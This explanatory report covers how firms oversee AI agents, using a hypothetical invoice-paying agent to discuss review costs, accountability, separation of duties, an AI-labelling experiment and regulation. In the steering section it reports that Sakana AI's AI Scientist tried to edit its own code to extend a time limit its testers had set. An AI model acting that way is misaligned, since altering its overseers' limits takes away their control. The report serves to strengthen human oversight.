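# Accountability, review work, skills and appeals when firms use AI agents

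## How a firm divides work between people and AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out using other software. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot writes, but an agent can log in to a system, change a record or send a payment itself. A firm that gives work to an agent still needs people to notice and deal with the agent's failures. This is called human oversight, and its success depends a good deal on everyday matters such as who has time to check the work and who has the power to stop a payment.

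Most current agents have two parts. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and an "action layer" connects the model to the files, databases and programs needed for those steps. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, point out that a person who gives an agent a goal also gives up discretion, because the model chooses the procedure. Mistakes can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the action layer executes it. Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap. They did their fieldwork in one computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. They closely observed experts studying agents, a setting quite different from a company's accounts department.

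Firms have taken up AI quickly, though official statistics seldom separate agents from other kinds of AI. In New York and northern New Jersey, the share of service firms using some form of AI in their business processes rose from 40 to 61 per cent in the year to August 2026, and the share of manufacturers rose from 26 to 51 per cent, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). In Britain, the share of businesses using AI doubled in a year to 32 per cent, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

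Official figures for agents alone are older and much lower. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 7 per cent of the British businesses that used AI in 2025 used agents, or about one in ninety of all British businesses. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above a billion dollars reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent the year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

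### An invoice agent in numbers

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 10,000 invoices a month from its suppliers. Its AI agent opens each invoice, looks for the matching purchase order and delivery note, enters the amount in the accounts and schedules the payment. Real firms have started to use AI for this kind of work. The New York Fed mentions one that introduced it for accounts payable and receivable with a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves or completes part of a system's work.

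The wholesaler's agent makes an error, such as paying a bill twice or missing a discount, on 2 per cent of invoices, or 200 a month. Each error that nobody finds costs the firm 500 dollars. The firm can assign a reviewer, a person who checks the agent's output or decides cases the agent passes on. A careful check takes the reviewer 6 minutes and costs 4 dollars. Its catch rate, which is the share of AI errors in the reviewed work that the reviewer finds, is 90 per cent.

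A careful check of a random invoice therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.90 × 500 = 9 dollars and costs 4 dollars. The monthly totals below compare three policies. The reviewers in the last column cost as much as careful reviewers but find far fewer errors.

| Per month | No checks | Careful check of every invoice | Check of every invoice, 40 per cent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 0 | 180 | 80 |
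| Errors missed | 200 | 20 | 120 |
| Loss from missed errors | $100,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Careful review halves the wholesaler's costs. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of errors, the firm's costs are the same with or without them, and if they catch fewer, it would spend less without them. The example is simpler than a real accounts department because it assumes that every error costs the same and that reviewers never hold up a correct invoice.

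### Who acts, who checks, who answers and who may challenge

The wholesaler has to choose which steps the agent takes alone. It could let the agent pay any invoice that exactly matches its purchase order and send the rest to a person. A case that the firm's rules send to a person is called an exception. Having fewer exceptions saves labour but leaves more of the judgement to the software.

A firm must decide separately whether people should also check invoices that the agent handled without any sign of trouble. If so, it must choose which invoices to check, who checks them and how much time they get, and say what reviewers may do when they find a problem. Passi and Singh advise firms to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, order a rerun, inspect its records or dispute an output before anyone relies on it. They want firms to make this work part of somebody's job, with training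 and hours set aside, because otherwise it falls informally to people who already have a full workload.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome and to bear its consequences. Software cannot lose a bonus or a job, so a person must hold this duty, wherever the organisation chart places the agent. The owner is the named person who answers inside the firm for what an AI agent does. At the wholesaler, this might be the head of accounts payable, who neither built the agent nor sees most of its work. Passi and Singh warn of this position, in which people remain formally accountable while losing sight of how decisions are made. They use researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

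Finally, the firm has to settle who may challenge a decision. Suppose the agent rejects a small supplier's invoice as a duplicate when the supplier actually delivered twice. Contestability is the supplier's practical ability to dispute the rejection and have someone reconsider it. The term also covers a clerk in the firm who thinks the agent is wrong. Whoever handles the dispute needs the agent's records and the authority to release the money, so providing an email address is not enough. If an outside company runs the agent, the firm may not hold those records, which is why Passi and Singh recommend that firms include access to logs and rights to an independent assessment in the terms on which they adopt an agent.

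### Supervising before, during and after the work

People can supervise an agent before it starts, while it runs and after it finishes. Passi and Singh call these steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance in advance. The wholesaler could cap single payments at 5,000 dollars, restrict the agent to approved suppliers and explain how to treat a delivery that arrives in two parts. Deciding how much to explain is difficult, and the laboratory team argued over it when they wrote test tasks for agents. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse on the minimal prompt, and the maximal one cost more to run. An agent given too little guidance fills gaps with its own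 assumptions, but a manager who spells out every case takes back much of the work the agent was there to do.

Some limits are also easier for an agent to get around than others. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit the testers had set. Instead of shortening the experiments, as it should have, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The wholesaler should therefore put the payment cap in the bank's software, where the agent cannot change it, as well as in the agent's instructions.

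Monitoring gives people a chance to step in before a small early mistake spreads through the later steps. It is also very demanding, because the supervisor has to interpret changing information at the agent's speed. Passi and Singh argue that agent builders should pick out the few cues that reveal a failure in time to act on it, rather than display everything. In their example, an agent classifies a fruit fly's leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher can plot both and see at a glance whether the lines move in opposite phase. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. A similar cue at the wholesaler would be the running total of the day's payments, shown next to the usual total for that weekday.

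Such cues do not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between the two programming languages without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The laboratory team also examines agents' outputs and records after they run instead of watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork offers better evidence about auditing than about live monitoring.

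Once the work is over, an audit reconstructs what the agent did. The simplest audit compares the output with the right answer, and another of the fruit fly tasks shows how this can fail. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the error only when they went through the agent's steps. An invoice agent could make the same kind of error by matching a bill to the wrong purchase order for the same amount. The payment would be correct this month, but the method would produce wrong payments later.

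Going through the steps takes time, however. Passi and Singh describe a test by Epperson and colleagues of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person needs half an hour to read that, five times as long as the wholesaler allows for a careful check. Agents can give short accounts of their reasoning, but these are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and Passi and Singh consider them a poor substitute for usable records.

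### What a supervisor needs

At whatever time people supervise, Passi and Singh hold that four conditions have to be in place.

- **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for. A reviewer at the wholesaler might know that the agent confuses suppliers with similar names.
- **Observation:** the supervisor can see and interpret the relevant steps as well as the result. The reviewer needs the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note side by side.
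- **Control:** the supervisor can direct the agent's work, for example by narrowing its access or requiring approval for certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the supervisor can pause, correct, reverse or shut down the work before errors compound. For a payment, this usually means before the money leaves the bank.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions. A pause button is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason they give is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Sales also play a part, because agents that finish their work without interruption often sell better. The framework is based on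 reasoning from earlier research and the laboratory cases. Passi and Singh do not measure how much a reviewer's catch rate falls when one of the conditions is missing.

### Formal and real authority, moral hazard and automation bias

A firm can give a reviewer the right to reject any payment and still have the AI agent decide in effect. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A reviewer who lacks the information needed to judge a payment has formal authority but not real authority.

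In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worthwhile. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both can raise their chances at the cost of more effort. An informed boss picks her own favourite project, which yields a profit B. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse by herself. The subordinate's favourite project brings her only a fraction α of B on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. With g(E) as the cost of the boss's effort, her expected payoff is

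E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

Suppose E is 0.1 and e is 0.9. The boss's own judgement then settles 10 per cent of decisions and the subordinate's settles 81 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The boss has formal authority over every decision, but when she is uninformed she does best to approve what the subordinate proposes, so her rubber-stamping isn't laziness.

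The formula also shows how much the boss gains by looking into things herself. Her gain from a small increase in E is B·(1 − e·α) per unit, so the return on her effort shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more in agreement with her. This is one reason to expect a reviewer's attention to fall as an agent improves. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards, and the invoice example involves a lot of both. If the head of accounts must approve all 10,000 invoices and spends 160 hours a month on nothing else, there is time for 1,600 careful checks. The agent has real authority over the other 8,400 invoices, even though the head of accounts formally approves them. Part of the theory does not apply to AI agents, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is a person who shows more initiative when given more say, and an AI agent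 has no career to advance. The argument about information does not depend on the subordinate's motivation.

A reviewer with enough time and information also needs a reason to use them. A worker may cut effort when the employer cannot observe it, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a reviewer at the wholesaler clicks "approve" on 100 invoices without opening them. On average, 98 of those approvals are correct, and the record looks the same as that of a colleague who read every line and happened to find few errors. The firm pays 4 dollars for each check either way.

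Automation bias is people's tendency to give a machine's recommendation too much weight against other evidence, including what they can see for themselves. It can affect even a reviewer who is trying to do the job properly. A reviewer might open an invoice for 40 chairs, see a delivery note for 30, and still approve the payment because the agent has marked the two as matching. Passi and Singh observe that when an agent is nearly always right, people become complacent more easily and find it harder to notice a failure.

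The overloaded manager, the reviewer who skips checks and the reviewer who trusts the agent's mark look alike from outside because each approves a wrong invoice, but the wholesaler would need a different remedy for each. More hours or fewer cases would help the manager. A bonus for errors found might motivate the reviewer who skips checks. The wholesaler could try hiding the agent's mark from the reviewer who trusts it until that person has compared the documents.

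## Who answers for an AI agent's work

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays a 4,800-dollar bill twice. A clerk started the agent that morning, a reviewer approved the batch, the head of accounts payable runs the department, and the IT department installed the software. Unless the firm has decided in advance who answers for the loss, each can reasonably blame one of the others. Blaming the agent achieves nothing, because accountability has to rest with a person.

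That person also needs some power over the agent. If they cannot see what it does, stop it or change it, they may be able to explain a mistake afterwards but can do little to prevent the next one.

### Five ways to assign accountability

A firm can hold the employee who launched the agent to account, or a named owner, the manager of the process, a committee, or several people who each answer for one stage of the work. At the wholesaler, their powers would typically look like this:

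| Who answers | Can see | Can stop | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who launched the agent | Own instructions and the result | The current run | The next instruction |
| Named owner | Records of every run, with error totals | The agent | Its instructions, limits and access |
| Manager of the process | Payments, complaints and staff workloads | Any payment | Procedures and staffing, seldom the software |
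| Committee | Monthly summaries and serious incidents | A type of use, at its next meeting | Firm-wide policy |
| Several people, by stage | Their own stage | Work at that stage | The rules for that stage |

Holding the employee who launches an agent accountable makes sense when the agent is a personal tool. Emma Wiles, a Boston University professor who studies how AI affects workers, told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that someone who drafts an email with ChatGPT will probably read it before sending it because their name is at the bottom. The invoice agent, by contrast, handles nearly 500 invoices every working day, and the clerk who starts it in the morning has no say over its instructions or its access to the bank. If the firm made that clerk answer for the agent's errors, it would create the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh warn of.

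Wiles recommends that every agent have a named owner who is held responsible if it does something wrong. This makes it clear whom to ask, but being named doesn't give the owner any powers. The wholesaler can test its arrangement by checking whether the owner could switch the agent off without asking anyone in IT. If not, the owner has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but little real authority.

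The owner also needs time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper that draws lessons for AI from delegation in human organisations, says it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. That number will depend on the agents. But an owner who has 20 agents and can spare one eight-hour day a week has 24 minutes for each, which is enough to glance at the error totals and do little more.

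The manager of a process answers for its results, whoever or whatever did the work. At the wholesaler, the head of accounts payable already answers for payments that clerks make, so she would also answer for those the agent makes. Cases often pass back and forth between the agent and a clerk, and this arrangement avoids arguments over which of them had the invoice when it went wrong. Its weakness is technical, since she may see the duplicate payment on the bank statement but not know why the agent made it or be able to change the agent's settings.

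Committees are better suited to decisions for the whole firm, such as whether agents may be used for payroll at all, than to everyday accountability. A committee that meets once a month cannot stop a payment that leaves the bank today, and its members share the blame so widely that none of them bears much of it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recounts how firms, through 2025 and into 2026, set up oversight committees, wrote policies and named an executive for AI governance, and argues that naming someone does less than people think. It cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and HR leaders in 89 countries, in which 64 per cent considered AI and decision-making very important to their success, while 5 per cent thought they were leading in it. Those figures show dissatisfaction, but not whether the named executives lack power or something else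 is missing.

Dividing accountability by stage matches how departments already work. IT would answer for the agent's logins, purchasing for the list of suppliers and their terms, and the reviewer for the invoices she approves. Each knows their own part well, but problems can arise between stages. Suppose a supplier agrees to a new discount and purchasing records it a week late. The agent applies the old terms still on record, the reviewer sees that the invoice matches the record, and the firm overpays. The agent and the reviewer both did what the firm asked, purchasing was only a little slow, and nobody was checking for such delays.

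The wholesaler should probably combine these schemes. The head of accounts payable would be the agent's named owner, with the power to stop it and to order changes, and the people at each stage would answer to her for their part. A committee could still decide which kinds of work agents may do. This recommendation rests on the principle that accountability should match powers, because there is little evidence on how different owner schemes affect error rates.

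### Owner records, approval limits and separation of duties

An owner record for the invoice agent could fit on one page. It would name the owner and a deputy to cover holidays, state the agent's purpose, and list the systems it can log in to. It would also give the largest payment the agent can make alone, the circumstances in which it must stop, and the date by which the owner must reconfirm it all.

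The date matters because agents change after a firm has approved them. The software supplier may replace the underlying AI model, or a colleague may connect the agent to another database, and the owner then answers for something she never agreed to. The owner may also change. If the head of accounts leaves in March and nobody updates the record, the agent will still be paying invoices under her name in April. The simplest safeguard is to make updating the record part of the leaving procedure.

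Approval limits express the record in dollar amounts. The wholesaler might let the agent pay exact matches of up to 5,000 dollars on its own, require a reviewer's approval between 5,000 and 25,000, and require two managers above that. A supplier could stay below the agent's limit by sending three bills for 4,000 dollars instead of one for 12,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the total that the agent can pay one supplier in a day or a week. Somebody has to have the right to raise these limits, but it should not be the reviewer who handles the cases above them, because she could raise them to reduce her own workload.

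Separation of duties is the principle that no one person should control a transaction from beginning to end. For instance, a clerk who enters a new supplier's bank details should not also approve payments to that supplier. A firm can accidentally lose this protection when it introduces an agent, because setting up one login with both permissions is easier than setting up two separate logins. An agent with both permissions might respond to a forged email by changing a supplier's bank details and then paying the next bill into the new account. The firm could prevent this by leaving all changes of bank details to a person in purchasing.

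*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* likens delegation to an AI agent to delegation between people. The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, is one of the best documented cases of delegation without separation of duties. In the early 1990s Nick Leeson ran both the bank's futures trading in Singapore and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses in an account numbered 88888. The losses exceeded 800 million pounds by the time the bank failed in February 1995. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that somebody else take over the settlement office, but Barings had not made the change. An inquiry by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision also found that managers were confused about who was supposed to supervise Leeson. He reported to managers in both Singapore and London, and each could assume that the other was watching him.

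An agent that pays the bills and also checks the payments against the bank statement would hold a similar combination of powers. It could miss its own errors without any intent to hide them. If it wrongly treats two bills from the same supplier as covering separate deliveries, it will pay both, then find both payments on the bank statement and report that everything agrees. A second agent may not help much if it runs on the same model and reads the same records, since it could easily make the same mistake. At some point in the month, a person or a quite different program has to compare the payments with what arrived at the warehouse.

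### Putting the agent on the organisation chart

Some firms have treated the agent itself as a member of staff. In the summer of 2024 Lattice, a software company, announced AI "employees" that it would onboard, train and manage like human workers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that the company withdrew some of their "rights" after criticism. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends that leaders manage an agent much as they would an employee, by defining its role and limits, deciding who is accountable for its work and evaluating it regularly. Fuller expects this to make AI's contribution easier to understand and to improve adoption.

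Wiles and researchers from the Boston Consulting Group tested one part of the idea, the label, in a randomised experiment published in July 2026 as *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Krass's summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, reports that the 1,261 participants were managers or executives in HR or finance who worked in the United States, Canada or the European Union. In the accompanying survey, 31 per cent said their organisation already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said it listed AI agents on organisation or work charts.

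The participants then had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. According to the trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), HR managers were to read material such as job descriptions, and finance managers were to read expense or budget documents. The order of the documents rotated so that each appeared equally often in every position. Participants had to work in the private sector, supervise other people and review documents of this kind at work at least once a quarter.

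The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups and told each group that the documents came from a different source: an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. They described both employees as reporting to the participant. The documents and errors were the same for all three groups, so any difference in what people caught had to come from the label or from chance. The researchers obtained 813 responses that they considered reliable.

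On average, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their charts, those who believed they were reading the work of an AI employee caught about 16 per cent fewer errors than those who believed they were reading the output of an AI tool. They were also 44 per cent more likely to ask somebody else to check the work again, according to *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026). They assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for errors to themselves and 8 points more to the AI (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*).

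Earlier accounts of the experiment reported a larger effect for managers in general. Kropp and colleagues wrote in May that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors, and O'Donnell repeated the figure in June. The July paper reports 16 per cent, and only for the subgroup.

Wiles attributes the result to the difference between using a tool and delegating to a colleague. She told Dunham that if you make a mistake in a spreadsheet, you think it's your own, but if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, you may come to believe that Steve made it. One manager the researchers interviewed works with an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. But managers examined the documents most carefully when they believed a human employee had written them. The researchers conclude that managers delegate to AI employees as they would to staff but don't monitor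 them the same way. Wiles suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad agent.

The labels were assigned at random, so the comparison within the subgroup is fair, but the subgroup is small. If 23 per cent of the 813 usable responses came from firms that list agents on their organisation charts, the subgroup has about 187 people, or about 62 per label. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find a difference in one of them by chance. The best protection against this is to name the subgroup in advance. The public part of the registration does not mention organisation charts, and the researchers have not published their detailed analysis plan, so outsiders cannot check whether they planned this comparison before they saw the data.

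The small average effect is also compatible with the subgroup result. If the label cut error catching by 16 per cent in 23 per cent of the sample and had no effect on the rest, the overall drop would be under 4 per cent, which might well be too small for a study of this size to detect.

Firms were not randomly assigned to list agents on their organisation charts. Those that do may use more AI, trust it more or review work less strictly, and any of these could explain why their managers responded to the label as they did. The experiment therefore does not show that taking the wholesaler's agent off the chart would improve its reviewers' work. It is still a reason to be careful about the wording, which costs nothing to change. If the 16 per cent drop applied to the wholesaler's reviewers, their catch rate would fall from 90 to about 76 per cent, and the firm would miss 29 more errors a month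 at a cost of more than 14,000 dollars.

The label also failed to create the goodwill that firms hope for. Rogelberg reports that participants in the AI-employee group were no more willing to adopt AI, while their concern about being replaced was 7 per cent higher and their trust in how their workplace would use AI was 10 per cent lower. This is evidence against Fuller's expectation about adoption, but much of Fuller's advice does not depend on the label. A firm can define an agent's role, set its boundaries and evaluate it every quarter while calling it "the invoice software". Kropp asks firms only to expect the change in behaviour and manage it, not to take agents off their charts.

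Krass reports that 98 per cent of participants in the experiment's control group asked for an additional review by a superior when told it would be free, and 45 per cent did so when told it would be costly. If reviewers can pass doubtful invoices up to the owner with no downside to themselves, the owner should expect to receive a great many. A firm could require reviewers to say what they checked and what they think is wrong before they pass an invoice up. The prospect of blame also affects how readily reviewers hand over a case or depart from the AI's recommendation, as a later section discusses.

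### What outside rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties of human oversight to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Matching invoices to purchase orders is very unlikely to count as high-risk. But if the wholesaler bought an agent to sift job applications, it would be the "deployer" of a high-risk system, the Act's term for the organisation that uses it. Putting a recruiter in charge of the final choice would not change this, because the European Commission's draft guidelines say human involvement has no effect on the classification, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk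 AI system* (2026) notes. If the wholesaler built such an agent itself, it would take on the heavier duties of a "provider", the Act's term for the supplier.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system that a private firm puts into service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Firms that use ordinary systems like the invoice agent already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original Act had required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

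*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, is addressed mainly to the providers of high-risk systems. A provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These requirements are close to Passi and Singh's conditions for effective supervision, but they cover what the system allows reviewers to do and don't address whether busy reviewers have time to do it.

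*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the deployer's duties. The firm must assign oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than a company or department, who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using such a system at work. The Act also gives people affected by decisions some rights to information and explanation, which are discussed later with appeals.

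The AI Act requires a human overseer, but Article 26 leaves the firm free to organise its own resources and does not require it to name one owner who answers for the results. IAPP observes that, in practice, teams asked about Article 26(2) point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A chart showing that a recruiter reports to the head of HR does not show that she has been trained, or that she may reject the agent's ranking without first getting permission. The Act has a similar gap on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Article 14 requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, while Article 26 does not mention the bias, although the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets in an hour.

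Britain's rules for financial firms go much further in naming who is responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the individuals who hold a firm's most senior functions, and each has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against her personally if she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. An AI agent that handles customers' payments would fall within some senior manager's area, whether or not she chose or understands it.

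In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built and operated, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. No AI agent was involved, but a manager who buys an agent from an outside company depends on a supplier in much the same way, and under this regime could not rely on the supplier's assurances alone.

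The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* lists several risks of AI agents, including that they may act without human validation and approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. The report suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. It creates no new obligations and does not tell firms to name an owner for each agent. FINRA's older Rule 3110 on supervision does require a brokerage to designate a registered principal, a supervisor with a formal qualification, for each type of business that requires registration.

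Singapore has addressed agents most directly. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and open to firms in any industry, so it suits the wholesaler better than the financial rules do. One of its four parts, on making humans meaningfully accountable, recommends dividing responsibilities among senior decision-makers, the teams that build or introduce agents, cybersecurity staff and users. It also recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. A firm could assign all these responsibilities to departments without naming anyone. The framework also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The wholesaler could do this by checking who approved each payment that turned out to be wrong, how long the approval took and what the reviewer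 could see at the time.

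## Which cases go to a person

A named owner with the power to stop the agent still cannot check everything it does. The wholesaler's head of accounts payable has time to check 1,600 invoices carefully each month, but the agent handles 10,000, so the firm needs rules for which invoices go to a person and which the agent can pay on its own.

### Five kinds of routing rule

The simplest rule is a value limit. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), revised in May, describes four levels of human involvement. At one end a person approves every action, and at the other people only audit the work afterwards. In between, some agents need approval at every significant step, such as making any payment, and others only at critical steps, such as making a payment above a set amount. A value limit is easy to explain and enforce, but it ignores how likely the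 agent is to be wrong. A 30,000-dollar rent bill that is the same every month goes to a reviewer, while a muddled 900-dollar bill from a new supplier does not.

Risk classes sort cases by type instead. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers customers' billing questions. It may send a standard reply about an invoice if it finds a complete match in the ledger. It has to stop if the records contradict each other, if the customer mentions hardship or fraud, or if the same complaint keeps coming back. Only a person may waive a fee. The wholesaler might use one class for new suppliers and another for payments into a bank account that has recently changed. The weakness of risk classes is that somebody has to think of each one in advance.

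A firm can also use the agent's stated confidence, for instance by sending a reviewer every invoice for which the agent gives a probability of a correct match below 0.95. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 97 per cent of the invoices with a score of 0.97 are matched correctly. A firm that has kept old scores together with the right answers can measure how far off the scores are and adjust them.

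Random sampling sends some invoices to a reviewer regardless of their value, type or score. It is a poor way to find individual errors, but it lets the firm estimate how many errors its other rules miss.

Finally, the agent can ask for help itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says the company trains its Claude models to do this by placing them in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. An agent needs to stop often enough to avoid misreading what the user wants, but it loses most of its usefulness if it stops at every possible question. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a study by Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The study also found some form of human oversight on 87 per cent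 of the agents' actions in simple tasks but only 67 per cent in complex ones, so people did not concentrate their supervision on the harder work.

### When a check pays for itself

Whichever rules a firm uses, it needs a way to tell whether they send too many cases to people or too few. Let p be the probability that the agent has made an error on an invoice, L the loss if nobody finds it, c the reviewer's catch rate and k the cost of a check. A check then prevents an average loss of c·p·L, so it pays when

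c·p·L > k.

Dividing both sides by c·L gives the break-even error rate, k/(c·L). For the wholesaler this is 4/(0.90 × 500), or 0.89 per cent, well below the agent's error rate of 2 per cent. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of errors, the break-even rate rises to exactly 2 per cent, so the firm gains nothing from their reviews.

However, the agent's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the wholesaler's rules flag 1,000 invoices a month, and those invoices contain 140 of the 200 errors.

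| Per month | 1,000 flagged invoices | 9,000 other invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 140 | 60 |
| Error rate | 14 per cent | 0.67 per cent |
| Errors a careful check finds | 126 | 54 |
| Loss avoided | $63,000 | $27,000 |
| Cost of checking | $4,000 | $36,000 |
| Net gain from checking | $59,000 | –$9,000 |

If the firm checks only the flagged invoices instead of all of them, it misses 74 errors rather than 20, but its total cost falls from 50,000 dollars to 41,000 dollars.

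Some invoices differ enough from their group's average to change whether they are worth checking. Suppose 500 of the other 9,000 invoices come from new suppliers and have an error rate of 2 per cent. The firm should add these to the flagged group. The possible loss also varies between invoices. Since k/c is 4.44 dollars, an invoice is worth checking whenever p × L exceeds that amount. At an error rate of 0.67 per cent, an error would have to cost more than about 667 dollars. A value limit therefore works best if the firm sets it lower for the kinds of invoices that the agent often gets wrong.

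Checking a random sample of the unflagged invoices fails this test by design. If the wholesaler checks 200 of them a month, it spends 800 dollars and avoids an average loss of 600 dollars. It spends the other 200 dollars to learn the error rate among these invoices. Without the sample, it would have no good way of knowing that the rate is 0.67 per cent rather than 3 per cent.

### Rare and very large losses

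A few very large errors can change the answer. Suppose one unflagged invoice in 100,000 is a forgery that would cost the wholesaler a million dollars. That adds 10 dollars to the expected loss on each invoice. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of forgeries, the average saving from a check rises from 3 dollars to 12, and checking all 9,000 unflagged invoices becomes worthwhile, even though a forgery would arrive only about once every eleven months.

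The firm can hardly know these numbers. Even if a year's 108,000 unflagged invoices included no forgeries, the true rate could still be as high as one in 36,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The catch rate is also uncertain, because a reviewer who is good at comparing an invoice with a delivery note may not recognise a forged letterhead. If a million-dollar loss would bankrupt the firm, it should be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, as people do when they insure a house.

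Looking for the dangerous cases is usually cheaper than checking everything. If nearly all the forgery risk lies in the 50 invoices a month that ask for payment into a new or changed account, the firm can check those carefully for 200 dollars. The reviewer could also phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. A payment cap in the bank's software would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the forgery.

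### When the reviewer can make things worse

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) allows for reviewers who do. It considers decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The AI produces a calibrated probability x that the statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x answers correctly.

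An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule follows directly. The firm should automate a case if

V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

and otherwise give it to a person. If the AI puts the probability at 0.9, for example, a person has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time on such cases to improve on it.

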